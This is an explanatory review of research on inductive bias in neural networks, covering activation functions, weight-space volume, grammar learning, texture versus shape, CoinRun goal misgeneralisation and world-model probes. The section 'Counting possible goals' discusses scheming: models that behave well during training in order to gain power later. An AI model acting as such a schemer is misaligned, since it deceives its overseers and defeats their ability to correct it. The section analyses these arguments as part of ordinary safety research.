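The search found very little improvement over ReLU for labelling pictures. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant close to GeLU, which engineers already use widely. Engineers had apparently arrived at a bias that suits pictures through years of trial and error on them.

The researchers then kept the same pictures but had the network output the digit as a number instead of choosing among ten labels. This makes the task less smooth, because a handwritten 1 can look much like a 7 even though the correct outputs are six apart. ReLU networks did worse than before, and replacing ReLU with the learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy. The better networks also computed more complex functions, meaning that their outputs rose and fell more along a straight path from one training example to another.

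Tabular data can have similar jumps, for example when the right answer depends on the day of the week. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. But the best level of complexity varied between datasets, and for some it was low. On one image dataset, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same complexity, so Teney and colleagues conclude that complexity is only one dimension of an inductive bias.

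The best bias can differ even between kinds of text. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small transformers, with 40 to 120 million weights each, on seven datasets of English text, computer code and mathematics questions. They learned two nonlinear functions from one dataset, then held them fixed while training new models from random weights. Only 128 numbers carried over to the new models, the heights of the points that define the two functions.

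Models whose functions came from the same dataset did better than standard transformers on all seven datasets. Functions learned from English worked about as well as the standard ones on mathematics, but functions learned from mathematics did worse than the standard ones on English and code. Many of the functions learned from mathematics didn't transfer from one type of mathematics question to another. Functions learned from scrambled text, which has the same words in random order, worked very poorly. The 128 numbers must therefore reflect some structure in the text beyond word frequency.

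In one of these experiments, Teney and colleagues froze the inner layers at their random starting weights and trained only the parts that convert words into numbers and back. On a set of mathematics questions, a four-layer model with standard activation functions got 22.3% right, compared with 39.5% for one with specialised activation functions. Full training raised the scores to 86.2% and 87.0%, removing most of the difference. Nobody knows whether the remaining advantage would persist in much larger models.

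The best bias also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs the bits needed to state it, plus some extra bits per example if its predictions are imperfect. Suppose three rules are available for recognising animals in photographs:

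- a shortcut based on the background costs 100 bits, plus 0.3 bits per example;
- a rule based on the animal itself costs 400 bits, plus 0.1 per example;
- a rule that also exploits the peculiarities of each place where the photographs were taken costs 2,000 bits and nothing more.

The shortcut gives the shortest description for up to 1,500 examples, the animal rule for 1,500 to 16,000, and the third rule for more than 16,000. Only the animal rule is reliable in a new place, so a learner given too few or too many photographs from the old places could choose an unreliable rule. In experiments with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that trained networks shifted from one kind of feature to another as the theory predicted.

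### Architecture or gradient descent

Random draws would tell us little about trained networks if gradient descent usually ended in unusual parts of weight space. We can test this by training networks with gradient descent until they fit a training set, then comparing them with networks found by drawing random weights until a draw fits every example in the same set. If both methods tend to give the same functions, the inductive bias comes mostly from the architecture. If gradient descent gives functions that work better on new data, it adds a useful bias of its own.

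Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each task and counted how often each function appeared. They compared these frequencies with the probability of getting each function from random weights that fit the training data. Drawing random weights until they fitted would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated the probabilities with Gaussian processes, statistical models that match random networks in the limit of infinite width. The frequencies and estimates agreed closely across several architectures, several variants of gradient descent and data such as handwritten digits and film reviews. The estimated probabilities of functions that fit the data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found functions near the top of that range. The paper concludes that gradient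 descent is not the main source of the inductive bias, although settings such as the batch size make a small difference.

Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. An ordinary cat-and-dog classifier and one that swaps its labels from date t onwards would therefore count as the same function if all the test pictures were taken before t. We can't tell from the close agreement which of the two classifiers gradient descent would favour, or which is more common among random draws.

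*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces how the dispute continued for finite networks. In 2022, Chiang and others proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger region than those that generalise badly. They reported that random search, which uses no gradients, also finds networks that generalise well.

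In 2024, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the network fitted the training data, and found that the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. They attributed the earlier result of Chiang and others to how that team had set the initial weights and scaled the loss. But Peleg and Hein could test only tasks with two labels and at most 32 training examples. If a random network assigned each label uniformly at random, about one draw in four billion would fit 32 examples. With ten labels and 600 examples, one in 10⁶⁰⁰ would.

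In 2026, Yang and others used methods from molecular simulation instead of blind guessing to estimate how much of weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. They also used much larger training sets. In many of their models, most weight settings with low training loss gave networks that did at least as well on new data as networks trained by carefully tuned gradient descent. In one example, the advantage over gradient descent disappeared once the network was wide enough.

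### Measuring the volume

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two results differed because of the amount of training data, so they studied training sets of intermediate size. Their networks have binary weights (+1 or −1), so the volume of a region is the number of networks in it. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, so the number of possible settings has almost 23,000 digits.

They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of networks that get A training examples and Q test examples right. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, estimates the relative sizes of these groups by a random walk. It starts with the same estimate for every group and a factor f of about 2.718, and then repeats four steps:

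1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new counts A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current group by f.
4. Once the walk has visited all groups about equally often, replace f by its square root and start a new count of visits.

Suppose one group contains 1,000 times as many networks as its neighbour. A random flip is then 1,000 times as likely to lead from a network in the small group to the large one as the other way round. If the estimates are correct, the algorithm accepts one in 1,000 moves into the large group and every move out of it, so the walk visits both groups equally often. If it visits one group too often, step 3 raises that group's estimate, which makes further visits less likely.

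Pakman and colleagues then looked at the networks that get every training example right and found the test accuracy at which these are most numerous. The numbers fall off so quickly on either side that a random draw from these networks would almost certainly have close to that accuracy. For the smallest network and MNIST digits, the test accuracies were:

| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent, all examples in each step | Gradient descent, small batches |
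|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Guessing among the ten digits would be right 10% of the time. With 30 examples, random sampling is much more accurate than guessing but only about half as accurate as gradient descent. With 600, it achieves most of gradient descent's accuracy, and the gap between the two falls from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The gap also shrinks in most of the other comparisons, which used a deeper network, a wider one and pictures of clothing. One of the exceptions is the deeper network on digits, where the gap between random sampling and gradient descent on all examples rises from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600.

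Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with that of Yang and others. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, and the ratio of error rates does not shrink in every comparison. Random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on all examples when there are 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when there are 600. Compared with gradient descent on small batches, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. So even for this one network, whether gradient descent loses its advantage depends on the version of gradient descent and on the measure used.

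The method is also very slow. The longest run took 645 hours for a network of about 152,000 weights and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues note that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks, and that they did not set out to model large-scale training. They also object to treating volume as a basic explanation, because generalisation depends on the test data as well as the training set, and the same set of weights could be mostly good or mostly bad depending on the test.

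### Counting possible goals

Some arguments about advanced AI systems also infer what training will produce from the number of possibilities. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses schemers, models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. A model that wants what training rewards needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training would help it pursue nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which the large number of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

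Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Yet trained networks often do well on new data, so counting possibilities as if they were equally likely gives the wrong answer. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that could take any of many values.

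Defenders of the argument answered that the overfitting case goes wrong by counting functions. They said that if we count settings of the weights instead, or count shorter programs more heavily, we should expect networks to generalise, and that such a count might still favour schemers. The random-sampling experiments support what they say about generalisation, but whether the count favours schemers depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

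Suppose we weight programs by length, and the goal that training rewards takes c bits to specify. A schemer can have any of a vast number of goals, but it needs s extra bits to work out that it is in training and that behaving well now will serve its goal later. As in Solomonoff's mixture, the weights of all goals together cannot exceed 1, so the schemers' total weight is at most 2^(−s), compared with 2^(−c) for the model with the rewarded goal. If c is 30 and s is 10, the schemers could have up to about a million times as much weight as that model. If s is 40, they have at most about a thousandth as much. Neither limit depends on the number of possible goals, which made the original argument persuasive.

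Random sampling and gradient descent gave different results on 30 digits, so even a correct count of weights would not show what gradient descent selects. The existing experiments also could not be applied directly to goals, because they classify networks by their outputs on test inputs. A schemer that behaved well on every test input would count as the same function as a model with the rewarded goal.

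## Training experiments in which the data fit two rules

Random-sampling experiments group networks by their outputs on a test set, so they cannot distinguish two rules that agree on the whole set. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing two rules beforehand, training a network on data that both rules fit equally well, and then testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. The training data favour neither rule, so if the network consistently follows one of them, the preference must come from its inductive bias.

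### Moving the first verb or the main one

The best-known example comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. To turn "The man will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "will" to the front. A child who hears such pairs could learn to move the first auxiliary, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules produce the same question from any sentence with one auxiliary, but different questions from "The man who has eaten will leave". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the man who has eaten leave?", and moving the first one gives "Has the man who eaten will leave?"

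By one estimate, sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Children still apply the main-auxiliary rule consistently from about age four and a half. Noam Chomsky and other linguists concluded that children must be born with biases specific to language, an inference known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Neural networks have no built-in grammar, so we can train one on similar data and see which rule it learns.

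In 2018 and 2020, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen used data that fit two rules to train networks that convert one sentence into another. According to Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, such networks failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule unless their designers built sentence structure into them. Later researchers got better results by training networks to predict the next word instead, or by training them for much longer. Which rule a network learns therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. However, most of the successes used artificial sentences.

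Yang and colleagues used more natural text. They trained GPT-2-type transformers from random weights on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, which is roughly what a child hears by age five. One version of the text left out every sentence that directly supports the correct rule for questions or for three other constructions. Another version included such sentences at their natural rate, about 0.2% for questions. A third set of models learned from Wikipedia.

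The test consisted of pairs of sentences, and a model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity, which means a higher average probability per word. In the question pairs, the first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical sentence. A model that always favoured the main-auxiliary rule would therefore score 100%, one that always favoured the first-auxiliary rule 0%, and one with no preference about 50%.

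| Model and training text | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, distinguishing sentences removed | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% |
| Transformer, distinguishing sentences present | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| Transformer, Wikipedia | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| Five-word model, distinguishing sentences removed | 60.7% | 56.8% | 56.9% |

The transformers' scores are all significantly above 50%, and Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can infer structure without direct examples. For questions, this is hard to accept because the five-word model in the last row did better than the transformer trained on the same text. The five-word model predicts each word from the previous four, so it cannot represent a rule that connects the start of a question to a gap much later in the sentence. Its score must come from combinations of neighbouring words,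 and the transformer's could too. More data did not help. With 100 million words of mixed speech and writing, including the distinguishing sentences, the transformer scored 51.9%, which is not significantly different from chance.

The evidence is stronger for words such as "himself" and "herself". In "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", "himself" must refer to the dad, although "girl" is also nearby. With the direct evidence removed, the transformer's accuracy on such sentences rose from 52.8% at 10 million words to 65.1% at 50 million, while the five-word model stayed below 50%.

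Restoring the distinguishing sentences had no consistent effect. For questions, a statistical analysis suggests that the transformers did slightly better without them, perhaps because the removed sentences are complicated and the remaining text is easier to learn from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other sentences may contain useful cues, so a filtered corpus may still favor one rule. Researchers who write artificial sentences can make sure that both rules fit every one.

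They also tried to give small transformers a more suitable bias, for example by training them first on nested brackets or by making them attend to grammatically related words. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not reliably help with the four constructions. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type of sentence in the test, but nobody removed the distinguishing sentences from its training data, so its score doesn't show which rule it would learn without them.

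### Word order and a second language

Small models do show a clear preference in another experiment with filtered text. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) took 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Wikipedia and rewrote every phrase in which a noun has several modifiers, such as a number and an adjective. The resulting text could contain "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs", but neither "two fluffy dogs" nor "fluffy two dogs". Models with 52, 110 and 350 million weights trained on this text gave the normal English order a higher probability in 76.0%, 73.3% and 70.0% of cases, respectively. The differences between sizes were not significant.

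People have a similar preference when they learn an invented language from phrases with one modifier each. But people's preference is usually strongest for phrases like "these fluffy dogs", while the models' was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs". One theory is that people put a modifier closer to the noun if the two often occur together. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld found that this theory did not predict the models' choices, and their experiment does not explain where the models' preference comes from.

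A network might also acquire such a preference from one language and apply it to another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested this with verb agreement. In "The dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with the subject, "dogs", rather than the nearest noun, "donkey". They trained models of the GPT-2-small type on 50 million tokens of a first language that included sentences like this, then on 50 million tokens of English that did not, so the English text fitted both the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule. A control group learned from ambiguous text in both stages. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two groups on artificial English test sentences, in percentage points.

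| First language | Shared vocabulary | No shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| English | +5.45 | +0.79 |
| German | +1.68 | +0.77 |
| Russian | +1.04 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | +0.53 | −0.26 |

In the "no shared vocabulary" condition, every token gets a new code number in the second stage, even if it occurred in the first. When both stages use English, the grammar stays the same and only the codes change. Most of the gain still disappeared, which we would not expect if the network had learned an agreement rule that didn't depend on particular words. Keeping 1,000 tokens in common was enough to restore the gain.

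Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the transformer's layers during the second stage, so only the parts that handle individual tokens could adapt to the new codes. They warn that ordinary training on several languages could give different results. In a smaller test with natural sentences, only the English-to-English gain was statistically credible.

### Texture and shape

Photographs can be ambiguous by accident. A photographed cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network could learn to recognise cats by either. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created pictures with conflicting outlines and textures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched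 either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' figures were 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

But nobody designed ImageNet so that shape and texture would predict the labels equally well. If texture is the better predictor there, the networks' preference for it comes at least partly from the data. Local detail carries a lot of information in ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

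Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. So this architecture can learn to rely on shape when texture doesn't predict the label.

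More recent papers dispute the size of the texture preference, and some dispute its existence. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of setting them against each other. They found that convolutional networks trained on everyday photographs rely mostly on local shape, while networks for medical images rely more on colour and those for satellite images more on texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture from only the background raises a network's shape score, even though the object's shape is unchanged.

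Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that many of the original pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. When the test allowed only a preselected set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply a shape share of 16% in the first test and 40% in the second, for the same networks and pictures. The shape share can also hide large differences in ability, since a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

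Kim and colleagues built a new test from clearer pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. However, the new test presents shape and texture in separate pictures, so it measures how well a network can use each of them. This is slightly different from measuring which one the network follows when they conflict.

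Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, rely more on shape than standard image networks do. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the original conflict pictures and found shape shares between 52.9% and 73.8%. By rewording the question, they moved one model's share between 49% and 72%, so a trained model's preference is not fixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still favour texture, and that using language during training shifts them towards shape.

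Tests of newer vision-language models have examined another conflict, between what a picture shows and what words suggest. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which seven models were shown a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written across it and asked to name the animal they saw. Six of them answered "Dog" in all 50 trials. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used altered versions of familiar images, including an optical illusion in which two circles normally only look different in size but were redrawn to be different. Models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 averaged 17% accuracy.

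But in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), open models shown pictures of things in unusual colours reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. We can't use the result of one of these conflicts to predict how a model will respond in another.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and sometimes receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so the rewards fit two possible goals, "get the coin" and "go right".

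When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They do not claim that the network contains an explicit goal or plans how to reach it.

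Such a test needs a baseline because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without seeking it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come only from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

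Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and a higher proportion reduced them further. In another replication, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level. An agent trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze needed more variation. When the cheese was always near the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to head for the corner, and it continued to do so until the area in which the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

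Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, so this agent generalised by colour rather than shape.

Every training level also had a wall at the end, so the agent could have learned to go to the wall rather than to get the coin or go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different rule from the part that chooses actions, although both had trained on the same levels.

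The researchers could run this test because they had thought of the wall. The agent's behaviour also fits a grue-like rule, "go right if the scenery is of a kind used in training, and otherwise stand still". To rule it out, someone would have to suspect it and build levels with new scenery. An ambiguous training set shows which of two rules a particular learner prefers, but "go right" covers every rule that gives the same actions on the test levels. The experiment cannot show how the learner would choose among those rules, including ones that nobody has written down.

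### When a learner drops a shortcut

"Go right" is a shortcut, and more data can lead a learner to give up a shortcut. In Marty and colleagues' theory, the learner chooses the rule that minimises the bits needed to state it plus the bits of error it leaves on the training examples, so we can calculate when the learner will switch rules.

Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to state and leaves 0.10 bits of error per example, while the full rule takes 500 bits and leaves 0.02. After N examples, the shortcut costs 50 + 0.10N and the full rule costs 500 + 0.02N. The two are equal when

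N = (500 − 50) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 5,625.

The learner uses the shortcut with fewer examples and the full rule with more. If the shortcut were more reliable and left only 0.04 bits of error, the learner would need 22,500 examples to switch to the full rule. If both rules left the same error, the denominator would be zero and the learner would never switch. This happens with a fully ambiguous training set, where more data of the same kind adds equally to each rule's total bits.

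The formula also suggests why a few exceptions can matter so much. Suppose 2% of the examples contradict the shortcut, and each of these takes 5 more bits to encode under the shortcut than under the full rule. The average difference is then 0.10 bits per example, and the formula favors the full rule after 4,500 examples, only 90 of which are exceptions. The theory is about labelled examples, not reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly explain the 2% result in CoinRun, but a similar effect may be involved.

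To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, though less reliably, as did a small watermark at the edge of the picture in some experiments. They used how quickly a network learns each rule to estimate how many bits the rule takes to state. For the colour rule, for example, they shuffled all the other features so that only colour still predicted the label. They then trained networks on more and more examples and added up the extra error made along the way, relative to the final network. If a network makes 0.5 bits of extra error on each of the first 100 examples and none after that, the estimate for its rule is 50 bits.

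From these costs they calculated how many examples a network should see before it switches from one feature to another, and compared this with when networks trained on all the features did switch. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was a less reliable guide to the answer, and they took longer to switch from the digit to the watermark when there were more watermark patterns to memorise. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but real networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

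These predictions are impressive, but they require training similar networks on each feature separately. Marty and colleagues could do this because they themselves had added the colours and watermarks to the pictures. With ordinary photographs, an engineer could make the same calculation for the background or the camera type by shuffling that feature, but not for a feature no one has identified.

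## Probing pretrained models with small new datasets

Fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by pretraining, so the pretraining data become part of the model's inductive bias. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a pretrained image model on 200 X-rays. Many rules fit those X-rays, and the millions of photographs from pretraining help determine which rule the model learns. To study this bias, researchers adapt pretrained models to small datasets they design and observe how the models extrapolate.

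### Architecture and initial weights

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested how much of a network's bias its initial weights can carry. They used a form of meta-learning that searches for initial weights from which a network can quickly learn any task of a certain family. For each task, the network takes one training step,

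θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ),

where θ is the initial weights and α contains a separate step size for each weight. The computer then adjusts θ and α to reduce the loss of the updated weights θ′ on further examples of the same task, and moves on to other tasks.

They meta-trained 430 models in this way. In one experiment, the networks had to learn 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters from five examples of each, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The networks with random weights took 200 training steps, and those with meta-learned weights took one.

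| Architecture | Random weights | Meta-learned from 30 alphabets | Meta-learned from ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Meta-learning from all the alphabets cut the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 62 percentage points to 5. When the earlier tasks came only from ancient alphabets, the lead was 34 points. Training on earlier tasks can therefore largely make up for an unsuitable architecture, but the architecture matters more when the new task differs from the earlier ones.

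Earlier data can also make a network worse at learning a new task. In another experiment, Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained the networks to learn remainders, such as the remainder of each number from 0 to 99 after division by 7. They used divisors from 1 to 20 for meta-training and from 21 to 40 for testing. The mean squared error was below 0.3 for the old divisors and above 50 for the new ones, whatever the architecture. In one test, an LSTM received a slightly noisy correct answer for all 100 numbers, so the test required no extrapolation. Its error was 113 after one training step from its meta-learned weights, compared with 38 after one step from random weights. Plots of a similar LSTM show it fitting curves that resemble remainders for the old divisors.

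### Learning which features matter

A learner may also acquire general assumptions about which features matter, known as overhypotheses. The idea goes back to Goodman. A child who has learned that balls are round and blocks are square may conclude that an object's name usually depends on its shape. The child can then see one example of a new kind of object and recognise others. In a 2002 study by Smith and others, 17-month-olds who learned names for shape-based categories over eight weeks later grouped new objects by shape.

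*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) looks for the same step in small transformers trained on invented sentences. In "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", "mundi" stands for a shape and the next two words for a colour and a texture. Each of the 32 nouns always has the same shape, but its colour and texture vary. The trained models always gave a familiar noun's shape a higher probability than a wrong shape. For new nouns they chose correctly about 51% of the time, no better than chance. Cacioli concludes that learning to predict the next word did not produce an overhypothesis.

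However, this test could not have detected an overhypothesis. The models had to choose between two shapes for a noun they had never seen, and knowing that every kind of object has its own shape doesn't help anyone guess which shape a "zull" has. In a follow-up, the models first read one sentence describing a zull. The average rank of the correct shape improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. This suggests that the models had not linked the shape to the zull. But they could hardly have done so, because training had never adjusted the codes for the new nouns and the models' internal activity was almost identical for all of them. This evidence leaves open whether ordinary pretraining produces overhypotheses.

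### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for larger assumptions, such as the laws of physics. They call it an inductive bias probe. It has five steps:

1. Postulate a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In a board game, for example, the input could be a list of moves and the state the resulting board.
2. Generate many small datasets consistent with the world model, meaning that the output depends only on the state.
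3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how closely their outputs for one input match their outputs for another.
5. Compare the results with those of an oracle, a learner that works directly from the true states.

The probe measures whether the pretrained model treats inputs as alike when their states in the world model are alike. It doesn't measure accuracy, because many continuations that respect the world model fit a small dataset.

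When there are finitely many states and the outputs are 0 or 1, two measures are enough. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same output. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is the probability that two inputs with different states get different outputs. Both are averages over the datasets.

Suppose someone starts at position 1 on a line and moves right or left. The sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both end at position 2, and "right, right" ends at position 3. The tester labels each position 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. A model that extrapolates from the position always gives the first two sequences the same output. We assume that when a model treats two sequences as different, their outputs still agree half the time by chance.

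| What the model extrapolates from | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The final position | 1 | 0.5 |
| The last move | 1 | 0 |
| The number of moves to the right | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three sequences end with a move to the right, so a model that uses only the last move gives them all the same output. Its R-IB is perfect, and the problem shows up only in its D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is the best score.

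For other kinds of output, they define the extrapolative predictability of two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ as

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))].

Here m_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D, ℓ is a measure of error, E_D is the average over datasets, and h is a function that predicts one output from the other. The higher the value, the better the output for xᵢ predicts the output for xⱼ. If the model extrapolates like the oracle, its predictability equals the oracle's for every pair of inputs.

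### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would acquire a bias toward Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its R² on new solar systems exceeded 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which nothing moves.

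In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the state, and fine-tuned copies of the pretrained transformer on them. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones, so the bias toward Newtonian states was weak. A second transformer, trained only on two-body systems with masses drawn from the same range, did no better.

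The researchers also tested whether the transformer could predict the force between a planet and its star. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the transformer on our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the other points. An oracle that used the two labelled points with the most similar states predicted the forces well.

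Finally, they fine-tuned the transformer on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the force. They then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) or F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

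Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The laws more likely differ because no short formula fits that function well. Either way, the network had not learned the inverse-square law.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt described the planet and its sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. The masses are constant within one system, so anyone who recognised the inverse-square law could have calculated all the missing values from a single known one. Most of the models' answers were poor. The formulas fitted to these answers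 were simpler than those for the orbital transformer, though Vafa and colleagues warn that the different set-up may explain this.

### Did fine-tuning destroy the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that probing a model by fine-tuning it damages what the probe is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment, but kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a linear readout, which predicts the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. In 50 tests outside the pretraining range, the correlation between predicted and true force was 0.91 for this readout, 0.45 for a linear readout from the raw positions, and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned transformer.

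They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbits the same star. After fine-tuning, the altered parts of the network carried less information about speed and distance, which the force depends on, but as much about mass as before. The shared star may explain the failure on our own solar system, but it explains the other force experiment less well, because the stars in those 9,000 systems had masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's.

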